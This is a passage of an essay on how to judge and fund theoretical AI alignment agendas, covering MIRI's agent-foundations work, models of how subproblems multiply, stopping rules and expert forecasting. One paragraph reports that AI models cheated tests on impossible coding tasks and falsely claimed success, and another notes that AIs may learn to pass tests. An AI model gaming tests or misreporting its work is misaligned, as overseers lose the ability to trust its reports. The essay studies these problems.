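On this view, counting closed problems misses much of the benefit. A researcher who works out why an agent takes the $5 may not have closed a problem, but she will be quicker to notice the same mistake in another design. Similarly, Poe had trouble with chess because he lacked the idea of a tree of moves, not because he lacked theorems.

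The defence is reasonable, but "less confused" needs a test, since people can feel less confused when they aren't. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who began in 2022, proposes one in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. Altair calls removing confusion the "sole guiding principle" behind the work, but also treats explaining an idea to others as a check, because someone who can't eventually convince anyone may still be wrong.

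Altair's problems differ from MIRI's and include what optimisation is, how to measure it, and how to tell whether a machine-learning system contains an agent. Altair leaves out decision theory, partly because MIRI had already studied it so much. Altair declines to say when any particular problem will be solved, but gives two forecasts that a funder could hold someone to: enough for a paper by the end of the third year, and a substantial body of results by the end of the sixth, "even if they turn out to be negative".

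One reader asked how anyone could tell, in less than a few years, whether such research was making progress. Another answered that Einstein was puzzled by light at 16 and took about ten years to develop a theory. This reader feared that asking for quick results would push people towards problems that are merely easy to explain. That may be right, but most people who are confused for ten years don't make a discovery like Einstein's, and a funder who accepts this argument from one researcher has to accept it from all of them.

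### How the work at MIRI ended

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. People sometimes mistake this for an admission that agent foundations had failed, but the 2017 push was a separate project. It involved much more engineering, and MIRI made it its main focus. MIRI had already begun a second agenda, about machine-learning systems, in 2016, and its *New paper* (2016) announced that each agenda would get about half of the researchers' time. MIRI's next strategy update after Soares's remark repeated it and made clear that it referred to the research begun in 2017.

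The agent foundations team continued at the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In 2023 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

The team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised its "stellar work" but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results soon enough, because AI was advancing so fast. A MIRI employee commented that the leadership had too little hope in the research to keep paying for it, but that he was glad the research existed. Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He also wrote that he had spent much of the first half of the year on the decision and on looking for other work.

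MIRI attributed the team's departure to the agenda's slowness. An agenda can be too slow even if its subproblems don't multiply without end, so the departure is only weak evidence about whether the team's problems would eventually have run out. One reader of the announcement asked for a post-mortem on the research itself, which would be better evidence.

### A neighbour with its own list

Vanessa Kosoy has worked on similar questions since at least 2018 in her *learning-theoretic agenda*. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she starts from AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which no computer can run. AIXI considers every world that a program could simulate, gives simpler worlds more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Kosoy lists five key problems with AIXI and with our understanding of similar agents, and breaks some of them into smaller problems.

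One of her subproblems concerns traps. Suppose that in one world action A leads to a good state forever and action B to a bad one, and in another world the outcomes are reversed. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, and its first choice is final. So no method of learning can guarantee a good result in both worlds.

Another subproblem involves guessing passwords. A password of 20 binary digits contains only 20 bits of information, but there are about a million possibilities, so an agent that can only guess will need about half a million attempts on average. This rules out the hope that an agent's losses while learning would depend mainly on how much information it has to learn.

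These are good subproblems by the standards of the decision theory case, because each shows exactly why a certain kind of guarantee is impossible. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that progress had been pretty good for the hours spent, that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole project, and that most of the work remained. She also said that newcomers could work on many of the problems in parallel. In a 2024 update, the Israeli nonprofit ALTER reported further work on infra-Bayesianism, a part of the agenda that deals with agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world.

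But her reason for including problems makes the list hard to finish. She argues that every fundamental question about intelligent agency matters for alignment, because an AI that lacks some aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity, and one that has an aspect nobody understands is probably misaligned. Taken literally, this makes every unanswered question about agency an all-of subproblem, including questions nobody has asked yet, so an outsider can't tell when the list is complete.

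Two of Kosoy's five problems also closely resemble problems on MIRI's list. "Value ontology", like MIRI's ontology identification, is about goals that refer to things the agent can't directly observe. "Cartesian privilege" is about agents that treat themselves as the centre of the universe, and overlaps with MIRI's naturalised induction. Someone who counts problems by name rather than by content would record these two as new.

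### Who is counting

In the table, two of MIRI's 15 problems are closed in principle, three are partly answered, seven are open and three no longer have their own headings. A supporter could say that researchers have made real progress on a third of the problems, but a critic could say that none are closed, because the agenda asked for methods that a limited reasoner could use and logical induction is impractical.

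Merging problems also changes the figures. The Löbian obstacle could count as part of Vingean reflection, utility indifference as part of corrigibility, and logical counterfactuals as part of the theory of counterfactuals. If the two problems about logical uncertainty are also merged, the list has 11 entries and only one is closed. The share closed is then 9% instead of 13% for the same research.

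New problems are even harder to count. Logical induction left at least three: making it fast, using it to make decisions, and proving guarantees that hold within a reasonable time. A reviewer could count these as three new problems or as one old problem that was never completely solved. The reliability of forecasts based on such counts depends on these choices.

The dates depend less on who is counting. The clearest success came in 2016, less than two years after MIRI published the list. Partial results have followed, but none of the other 13 problems has an answer that most researchers accept. Lack of effort may explain some of this, since the team was tiny and MIRI focused mainly on other work from 2017 on.

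Vague wording probably explains more of it. Soares and Fallenstein asked for a "satisfactory" set of starting probabilities, and asked whether anyone could formalise logical counterfactuals "in a satisfactory way". Garrabrant and colleagues could answer the first question because they turned "satisfactory" into an exact criterion. Nobody has yet done the same for logical counterfactuals, whereas the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis started from an exact statement of the problem.

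A fair list should give each problem's original wording, who declared it closed, and on what evidence. If a problem has been renamed, both names should appear in one entry. It also helps if a supporter and a critic draw up separate lists and then compare them. An entry they agree on is probably sound, but if they disagree, the problem most likely never had a success test.

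## Estimating whether the subproblems will run out and when to stop

A supporter and a critic can agree on a list of fifteen open problems and still disagree about whether it covers most of the work or only the start. Three simple models can turn such a list into a forecast. Their inputs are mostly guesses, so the models are best used to find out which guesses make a difference to the forecast.

### How many new problems each one opens

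The *branching number*, m, is the average number of new necessary subproblems that appear for each one researchers work through. Only all-of subproblems count, because researchers can ignore a new any-of route if they already have one that works.

If m is 0.8, one problem leads on average to 0.8 new ones, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The total, including the original problem, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If m is 0.95, the total is 20, so a small increase in m can quadruple the work.

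Individual problems also vary widely around the average. Suppose the number of new problems each one creates follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events with a steady average rate. When m is 0.95, about 39% of problems lead to no others, while a few eventually lead to hundreds.

When m is above 1, the expected total number of problems is infinite, but a chain can still end by chance. The probability q that it ends satisfies q = e^(m(q − 1)), because the chains from all the new problems must end too. For m = 1.2, q is about 0.69. If an agenda starts with ten such problems, the probability that all ten chains end is only about 0.02. One chain ending is therefore poor evidence about the agenda as a whole.

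A small number of closed problems gives only a rough estimate of m, the average number of new problems that each one opens. Suppose researchers have closed 20 problems and opened 19 in the process. The estimate of m is 0.95, with a standard error of √19/20, or about 0.22. Two standard errors either way gives a range from 0.51 to 1.39. If m is 0.51, one problem leads to about two in total, counting itself. If m is 1.39, half of the chains never end. For an estimate of 0.95 to be two standard errors below 1, the researchers would have to close about 1,500 problems, and MIRI's 2014 list had only 15.

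The model also treats all problems as equally hard. A growing list can still run out if the new problems are easier than the old ones, as in Smullyan's game with the numbered balls. If m has been above 1 for two years, the researchers should have to show that the new problems are easier.

### Problems that reopen each other

Some chains of subproblems continue without producing new ones. For example, a team settles on a definition, finds that the theorem it wanted is false, revises the definition, and has to start the proof again. The list of open problems would contain the same two every year.

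Engineers have the same trouble when changing one part of a product forces changes to others. Smith and Eppinger (1997), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, modelled it with a *work transformation matrix*, a table of how much rework each task creates for the others. In one of their examples, completely redesigning a camera's shutter means redoing 30% of the viewfinder's design work. By the time the camera's four linked parts need no more changes, the designers have done the viewfinder work almost four times.

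In this invented matrix for the definition and the theorem, each number is a fraction of the original work on the problem in that row.

| | Created by redoing the definition | Created by redoing the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Rework on the definition | 0 | 0.4 |
| Rework on the theorem | 1.5 | 0 |

The team starts with one unit of work on the definition and one on the theorem. Doing that work creates another 0.4 units on the definition and 1.5 on the theorem, and doing those creates 0.6 units on each. The work falls by 40% every two rounds, so it eventually shrinks to almost nothing. By then the team has done about 3.5 times the original work on the definition and 6.25 times that on the theorem.

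If the 0.4 is 0.8 instead, the first round creates 0.8 and 1.5 units, and the second creates 1.2 units for each. The work grows by 20% every two rounds and never ends.

The general test uses the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is roughly the factor by which the work grows or shrinks in each round. The work converges if this is below 1. With two problems that only reopen each other, it is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, so about 0.77 in the first case and 1.10 in the second. For a longer list there is a quick check: if every problem creates less rework in total than the work people put into it, the process must converge. (The first example fails this check and converges anyway, so failing it proves nothing.)

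Smith and Eppinger tried the method on brake design at General Motors, where 28 design parameters all depended on one another. They scored each link 0.5, 0.25 or 0.05, based on how important engineers said it was. The engineers believed that noise, pulsation and wear were causing the repeated redesigns. But the group of parameters that took longest to settle concerned stopping distance, mainly the car's deceleration and the force needed on the pedal. Researchers may be just as wrong about which of their problems keeps reopening the others.

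Rough scores are good enough to find that group, because multiplying every number by the same amount doesn't change which problems belong to it. They are much less reliable for judging whether the work will end. If the true numbers in the first example were 30% higher, its eigenvalue would be just above 1.

The model also assumes that people know all the tasks and links and that these stay fixed. Smith and Eppinger think this is reasonable for brakes but less so for a completely new technology, and alignment theory is much less settled than brake design. They advise abandoning a process that doesn't converge, or changing the specification and restructuring the problem, and that advice still applies here. The team could cut one of the two links by freezing its definition for a year and accepting whatever theorem it can prove.

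### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Often an agenda has closed too few problems to use either model. In an essay on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests a way to estimate the chance of solving a problem when its difficulty isn't known even to within a factor of ten. He treats the difficulty as *log-uniform* between two limits, so each doubling of total effort is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem.

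Say the limits are 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. That range contains about ten doublings, so the chance of success in each is about 0.10. If researchers have worked for 100 researcher-years without success, they have passed a little over three doublings. The chance of success in the next one is then ln 2/ln(10,000/100), or about 0.15.

Oddly, the chance rises with every failure, because the model assumes that the problem is solvable and needs at most 10,000 researcher-years. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some problems turn out to be impossible. The third and fourth columns below start with a 30% chance that the problem is impossible.

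| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance for the next doubling if the problem is certainly solvable | The same chance if it may be impossible | Chance that it is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Each doubling also takes twice as much work as the one before. Even if the problem is certainly solvable, raising the chance of success by one percentage point takes about 7 researcher-years after the first 100 and about 33 after the first 1,000.

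Cotton-Barratt warns that one subproblem may contain nearly all the difficulty, in which case solving the others barely helps, so a solved subproblem may be little reason to raise the estimate. There is also little evidence for the shape of the distribution of difficulty. He considers the Pareto distribution as an alternative, and a commenter in *how to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why anyone should expect difficulty to follow it. The same question applies to the log-uniform distribution.

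Failure is also ambiguous because the problem may be easy and the approach bad. The economist Nicholas Wu (2026) shows in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* that people who know how hard a problem is should never return to an approach they have abandoned, but those who don't know should alternate between trying new approaches and going back to old ones.

An example with invented numbers shows why. In it, half of all approaches are sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year's work on a sound approach has a 0.8 chance of succeeding if the problem is easy and a 0.2 chance if it is hard. After one failed year, a second year on the same approach has about a 0.11 chance of succeeding, while a year on a new approach has a 0.22 chance, so switching is better. But after ten approaches have failed for a year each, the problem is almost certainly hard. Another year on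 an old approach then has a 0.09 chance and a year on a new one has a 0.105 chance, so going back is better if new ideas take months to find. Wiles finished his proof of Fermat's last theorem by going back to an approach he had dropped three years earlier.

### A date, a result and a fallback

To decide when to quit, researchers and funders need a *stopping rule* as well as a forecast. The rule, agreed at the start, sets a date, a result that would justify continuing past it, and a plan for redirecting the people and money if that result doesn't appear.

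A fallback is easy to forget, but people without one tend to stay with their current agenda. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Michelson and Morley's experiments counted heavily against it in 1887, but physicists gave it up only after Einstein published special relativity in 1905, which may have made the aether easier to abandon by giving them an alternative.

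When Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, he gave estimates that make up much of a stopping rule. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained networks automatically, make this work on real-world data, and use the explanations to make good enough predictions. He added that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

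He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network.

The time limit makes the 10% estimate much more useful. Suppose a failing agenda has a 50% chance of visibly failing within a year, and a successful one never looks like a failure. After a year without visible failure, ARC's chance of success would rise to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. If a failing agenda had an 80% chance of visibly failing in that time, ARC's chance would rise to about 36%. If nobody could recognise failure, it would stay at 10%.

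So the estimate should be paired with a result. ARC has already named a suitable one, simple trained examples whose structure it fully understands, but hasn't set a date for it. A donor could combine the two by deciding that if ARC has no such example 12 months after Christiano's estimate, she will give her money to its work on random networks, which has produced results, or to a different agenda.

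### Deadlines and long bets

A 10% chance of success can be worth pursuing. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If success removed the whole risk and nobody else could have achieved it, a 10% chance of success would reduce the risk by two percentage points. His estimate of 0.4 points therefore already allows for a good deal going wrong.

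He also argues that if every similarly funded safety project were as promising, some would succeed. Ten independent agendas with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success. That chance is lower if the agendas share assumptions, as alignment agendas often do. Still, a funder can be right to support such agendas even if she expects most of them to fail.

Deadlines can end such bets too early. Wiles would have had no proof to show a funder in 1988, six years before he completed it. Deadlines can also push researchers towards easy problems, as one reader of Altair's agenda feared.

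But a funder can set a deadline for a partial theorem, a counterexample, or a clear account of why the current approach fails, rather than for full success. She can also set deadlines at each doubling of the effort instead of every year. In the example above, researchers have put in 100 researcher-years, and the next 100 have a 0.09 to 0.15 chance of success. If she plans to stop after that, she should fund the work only if success is worth more than roughly 700 to 1,100 researcher-years. After 1,000 researcher-years without success, it would have to be worth between 3,300 and 7,600 to justify another 100. Further funding can therefore stop making sense even though nobody has shown that the goal is impossible.

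How the funder treats failure matters too. Wu also models an investor paying an entrepreneur to solve a problem. Both want success as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur spends too long on each approach and tries fewer new ones than would be best. In some cases, the best contract has the investor tolerate early failure or even reward it. A research funder could do this by promising to fund the next project of anyone who shows convincingly that their current one won't work. Otherwise, the people most likely to notice that an agenda is failing have a good reason not to say so.

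### What AI labour speeds up

All these estimates assume that people do the work at roughly the usual speed. For precisely stated problems, this is no longer true.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, was that any method for solving a logic problem called 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some fixed c above 0. The problem is to decide whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition joins three yes-or-no variables, or their opposites, with "or". Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written refutation with a Lean proof, and Anthropic then published its own. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that two researchers had already posted simpler proofs. A month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification.

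Solving this problem reopened others. Many theorems had the form "if the hypothesis is true, this task can't be done quickly". As Fortnow points out, their conclusions may still be true, but the theorems no longer support them. The new algorithm also gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Solving a subproblem in an alignment agenda can likewise fail to help with its parent problem, if applying the solution there takes more work than it saves.

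People may also understand a closed problem less well if they didn't solve it themselves. The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery to an internal Claude model and describes human understanding of the text as "some parts".

AI has sped up work on vague problems much less than work on formal ones. An AI refuted ARC's conjecture about squared errors, but ARC still lacks the definition of "mechanistic" that the conjecture was meant to make unnecessary. An agenda with five formal problems and five vague ones, each needing a year of work, would still take just over five years if AI solved the formal ones a hundred times faster.

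Speed alone doesn't change the branching number either. If a team has ten open problems and closes 20 a year, then with m at 0.95 the list shrinks by one a year and runs out in ten years, or in one year if AI makes the team ten times faster. With m at 1.2, the list grows by four a year, or by 40 a year with the same speedup.

AI could raise or lower m itself. A team that can test a proposed definition in an afternoon can discard bad ones before building on them, which would lower m. But AI also makes it easier to generate new questions, and someone has to decide which are necessary.

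Faster work also makes failure more informative. If AI systems put the equivalent of 1,000 researcher-years into a precise problem and make no progress, the chance that it is impossible rises to 56% in the table above. People working without AI might take decades to learn as much.

### Sorting problems by how people check the answers

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can check formal work with mathematics and empirical work with experiments, but they can only think and argue about conceptual work, as in philosophy. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research but fairly optimistic about automating formal and empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of judging such work.

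Carlsmith's conceptual examples include eliciting latent knowledge and reasoning under logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* proves many theorems about the second, and anyone can check them, but they can't show that the paper's criterion captures what people mean by good reasoning. Carlsmith thinks much of the value of formal alignment work is meant to lie in capturing ideas like this. An agenda's "formal" subproblem may therefore consist of an easy proof and a hard choice of definition, and AI labour mainly speeds up the proof.

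Conceptual problems can also become testable. Carlsmith notes that this happened to early proposals for supervising advanced AI as AI systems improved. He isn't sure that conceptual work will be harder to automate, since AI systems already do decent philosophy and don't have to wait for experiments to do it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the stronger objection that empirical work is harder to check than it looks. An AI that tests another AI for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to read the results. Together these decisions can determine whether the experiment means anything, even though each one looks like a detail. As elsewhere in alignment research, real-world results may come too late to correct the mistakes.

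Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve how people check everything else. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. This would show which methods catch planted errors, though AI systems' own errors may be different. Breaking a judgement into smaller ones may also help, but only if people can judge the smaller ones more reliably, which is Dennett's test applied to checking answers instead of finding them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* treats whether this kind of breakdown helps as an open question for alignment research.

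A count of closed problems becomes less reliable as AI closes more of them. The same paper reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. In mathematics, a proof checker stops most of this, but conceptual work has nothing similar. If an agenda needs 20 conceptual answers and each has an independent 5% chance of a hidden error, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%.

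It therefore makes sense to tally each kind of work separately and set different deadlines. If a few months of serious AI effort fail to solve a formal problem, that may now be enough to justify stopping or restating it. For a conceptual problem, the first deadline could be for a statement precise enough for an AI to prove or refute, and an argument, open to critics, that settling it would help with the parent problem.

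## Whether an agenda can be judged before its results are in

Once you know about Gödel, it is easy to see warning signs in Hilbert's programme, such as Ackermann's remark that the last theorem seemed as hard as the whole problem. But Wiles was also stuck on one last bound in August 1994, and he found it in September. If he had failed, people would probably cite his gap as a warning sign too. A sceptic can therefore object that only hindsight separates the agendas that pay off from the ones that don't, and that any list of signs comes from people who already knew the outcomes.

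The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought one could be "wise" about a line of research only after the event, but that people could still track how well it was doing while it was going on.

### Keeping score

Lakatos judged *research programmes* instead of single theories. A programme is a series of theories that share a *hard core* of claims. Its supporters refuse to give up these claims but are willing to change their other assumptions. For example, if a planet strays from its predicted path, a follower of Newton keeps the law of gravity and looks for another body pulling on the planet.

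A programme is *progressing* while it keeps predicting new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if it only explains facts after someone has found them by chance or a rival has predicted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives one of Lakatos's favourite examples of progress, in which Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when and where a comet would return, and it returned as he had calculated.

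Lakatos's best case for patience is in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, because every atom is built from hydrogen atoms. Chlorine, at about 35.5, didn't fit. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and kept improving the methods of purification, with some success. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas gave up and called the theory "without foundations". The chemist Marignac accepted Stas's measurements but replied that imperfect methods might still explain them.

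Marignac was more or less right. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school found that atoms of one element can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still have different weights. About three quarters of chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 and the rest close to 37, so the average is 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. Frederick Soddy compared the old measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty.

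Lakatos concluded that nobody ever had a rational reason to abandon Prout's programme. That is only mildly reassuring for someone funding research, because the decisive idea came from a different programme, and Prout's followers, who relied on chemical methods, weren't close to it. Lakatos's account also departs from the history. He admits in a footnote that Prout denied there were any exceptions and gave chlorine's weight as exactly 36.

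Theorems don't predict new observations, so mathematical work has to be judged in some other way. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, suggested that a fact people already know can still count in a programme's favour if nobody designed the programme to explain it. Einstein's general relativity, for example, gained support this way by explaining an old puzzle about Mercury's orbit. *Logical Induction* does well by this standard, because its designers aimed at two properties and got ten more. A decision theory that gains a new clause whenever someone invents a new dilemma does badly, even if every clause works.

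### Why not wait a little longer?

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and chief opponent, replied in Lakatos and Musgrave's collection that these standards have practical force only with a time limit, because a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. Without a limit, he thought, they were a "verbal ornament". But any limit is open to the objection "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

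Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with giving advice. He wrote that people can rationally stick with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they don't deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk. He wanted the scores of rival programmes recorded and publicly displayed at all times.

Lakatos still advised journals to refuse papers from people who persist with a degenerating programme, and research foundations to refuse them money. Feyerabend's objection applies again here, because some of those programmes would have recovered.

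The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a research programme that recovered after being judged degenerating. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, argued that attempts to explain differences between groups' IQ scores by environment were degenerating compared with explanations based on heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported that younger generations were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity couldn't explain. A foundation that had followed Lakatos's advice would have cut off funding for the environmental programme before it took the lead. The Encyclopedia still considers Feyerabend's dilemma an open problem.

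The difficulty of judging an agenda before its results are in matters less to a funder than to a philosopher, because another year of funding for one agenda uses money that could go to another. A funder can stop at an agreed date without claiming that the agenda will never pay off. If the agenda has an honest public record, somebody else can pick it up later.

### Ideas worth pursuing that are probably false

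In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought people could rationally pursue a line of research that was solving problems faster than its rivals, even if the rivals had solved more in total. Thomas Nickles later used the term "heuristic appraisal" for judging how promising an idea is for future work, rather than how well the evidence supports it.

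*Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher 2022) gives examples of what can make a theory worth pursuing, a quality philosophers now call *pursuit-worthiness*. The theory may be testable, come with a useful analogy, or suggest new experiments. None of these has to make the theory more likely to be true.

Which agenda a researcher should pursue also depends on how many others are working on each. *Intellectual courage and inquisitive reasons* counts a better division of labour among researchers as a reason to pursue an improbable theory, and as part of why doing so can be courageous rather than reckless. Suppose agenda A has a 50% chance of being sound and agenda B has a 10% chance, and each researcher on a sound agenda has an independent 50% chance of making it succeed. If five people already work on A, a sixth raises its chance of success by about 0.8 percentage points, while the first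 person to work on B raises its chance by 5 points. If success on either would be equally valuable, a researcher choosing between them should work on B, even though she thinks A is five times as likely to be sound.

*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) treats such choices as weighing an idea's benefits against its costs. It also matters whose benefits and costs these are. *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* (Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer) argues that pursuing something is rational only for a particular person or group with particular goals. A student who wants to learn logic and a donor who wants safer AI can therefore disagree about an agenda without either being mistaken.

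In *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, Lichtenstein uses cases from astronomy, geology and biology to argue that when scientists seem to disagree about which theory is currently best, they often disagree instead about which will be best later, or about which questions matter most. Daniel Dewey and Nate Soares's exchange about MIRI fits this description fairly well, since they disagreed mainly about what MIRI's theorems were for.

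*Sins of inquiry*, by DiMarco and Khalifa, gives outsiders a bigger part in judging an agenda, since it starts from whether people can criticise a pursuit. Critics have little to work with if an agenda has no test for success. But even if people know what makes an idea promising, they may not be able to recognise promising ideas reliably.

### Support without a test

Richard Dawid argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists can have reasons to believe string theory, and not merely to work on it, even though it has gone decades without a direct experimental test. The theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. He gave three reasons. Physicists have searched hard for alternatives and found none. Earlier theories in the same field that had similar support later passed their tests, as when physicists found the Higgs particle in 2012, 48 years after its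 prediction. String theory also explains some things that nobody built it to explain.

Invented numbers can illustrate the first argument. Suppose a problem is equally likely to have few possible solutions or many. The leading theory has a 50% chance of being right if there are few and a 10% chance if there are many, so its overall chance is 30%. Now suppose a long search finds no alternative, which has an 80% chance of happening if there are few solutions and a 40% chance if there are many. "Few" is now twice as likely as "many", and the theory's chance of being right rises to about 37%. If hardly anyone had looked, the search would probably have found nothing in either case, so the theory's chance would have stayed close to 30%.

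The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk objected in *Nature* in 2014 that excusing theories from experimental tests would damage science. Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival approach to quantum gravity, accepted that physicists use arguments like Dawid's to decide what to work on, but thought it dangerous to treat them as confirmation. A simpler worry is that physicists may have found no alternatives because most of them were working on string theory.

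Both of Dawid's main arguments support theoretical alignment less well than they do string theory. Few people have searched for alternatives to any given agenda, and the field doesn't yet have a record of untested ideas that later proved right.

### How well experts predict research

The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of experts score grant proposals. An analysis of more than 130,000 funded grants found that, among applicants with similar records, grants with scores about ten percentile points worse had roughly 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

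Fang, Bowen and Casadevall re-analysed the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%, where most of the hard funding decisions now fall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). Peer review scores explained only about 1% of the variation in these grants' productivity. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the scores would identify the more cited one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

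These findings are compatible, because a small average difference that is clear across 100,000 grants is still nearly useless for choosing between two good proposals. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones, and suggest that the NIH could choose among the top 20% by lottery.

The broad pattern probably applies to theory too. Reviewers of an alignment agenda should be able to spot a missing argument or a goal that nobody defends, but they shouldn't trust their ranking of the agendas without these flaws. The exact figures don't apply, because they come from biomedical research and are based on citations, which an agenda can collect without getting closer to its goal.

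Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed experts in language processing pairs of research ideas and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards, raised this to 60%. With so few pairs, the 48.9% could easily be off by 15 points either way, but it doesn't suggest great foresight. The experts were also often misled by mathematically complicated ideas that didn't work, which is a weakness for anyone judging theory.

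Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs, and it got 64.4% of the same 45 right and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without that training, the models they tried did no better than chance. A year later, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reported 77.1% from a much smaller model after similar training. But Wen and colleagues excluded papers that weren't empirical, and nobody has a record of 6,000 finished theoretical agendas to train a model on.

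Experts may be better at knowing which results they can predict than at predicting them. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts answered about 20% correctly, and AI models from around the end of 2025 scored between 14% and 26%. The experts also rated how predictable each outcome was without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on the most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they judged the outcome to be.

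Sehwag and colleagues left out purely theoretical studies, so we can only guess whether theorists know their own limits this well. A funder could easily find out by asking reviewers to give each subproblem a probability and say how predictable they think it is, then comparing their answers with what happens.

Better AI models may forecast more accurately, so older comparisons with people date quickly. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people given the same evidence as GPT-4o predicted the timing of 100 AI-related advances better than it did, scoring 0.65 against 0.54, but GPT-4o was a 2024 model. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because results vary by chance. *TasteVal* (2026) estimated this unavoidable error from the variation in results when 24 machine-learning experiments were repeated nine times each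 with new random starting points.

### Measuring a young field too early

Some alignment researchers think outside judgement can do harm even when it is accurate about what it measures. The dispute is clearest in the replies to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay about alignment auditing (investigating an AI system for worrying goals or behaviour). The essay argues that alignment researchers can't tell whether their work is succeeding, whereas people who design network architectures can check whether prediction error falls. It proposes testing auditing tools by how much they help an AI agent find problems that researchers planted in other models.

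One critic replied that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He argued that if physicists after Galileo had picked a number to improve, they would have missed most later advances, since nobody knew which numbers mattered. In his view, the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. He thought that junior researchers are right to be unsure what to work on in such a confusing field, and that great researchers can judge the quality of their own work.

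The essay's author agreed that bad metrics are worse than none but defended this one. He also argued that people with a real insight can prove it by solving a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945. They don't need to have named the problem in advance.

The critic is right about metrics for a whole field, especially since an AI that knows how people test it may learn to pass the tests. Wen and colleagues' result makes it harder to share his trust in great researchers' judgement. Ackermann and Bernays were excellent logicians, and both believed an incorrect proof.

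Setting a success test for one subproblem is much less risky than judging a whole field by a single number, because the researchers choose the test themselves and can replace it when they understand the problem better, so long as they record the change. Turing defined a mechanical method to answer one precise question, and his definition also cleared up a general confusion about what such a method is.

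*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests also asking whether a young approach is likely to lead to better ones, even if it can't solve the problem itself. One commenter proposes asking whether the work is valuable only if its assumptions are right, or whether much of its value comes from finding out where they are wrong. The commenter's question is easier to answer early, because researchers can list their assumptions and say what they would learn if each one failed.

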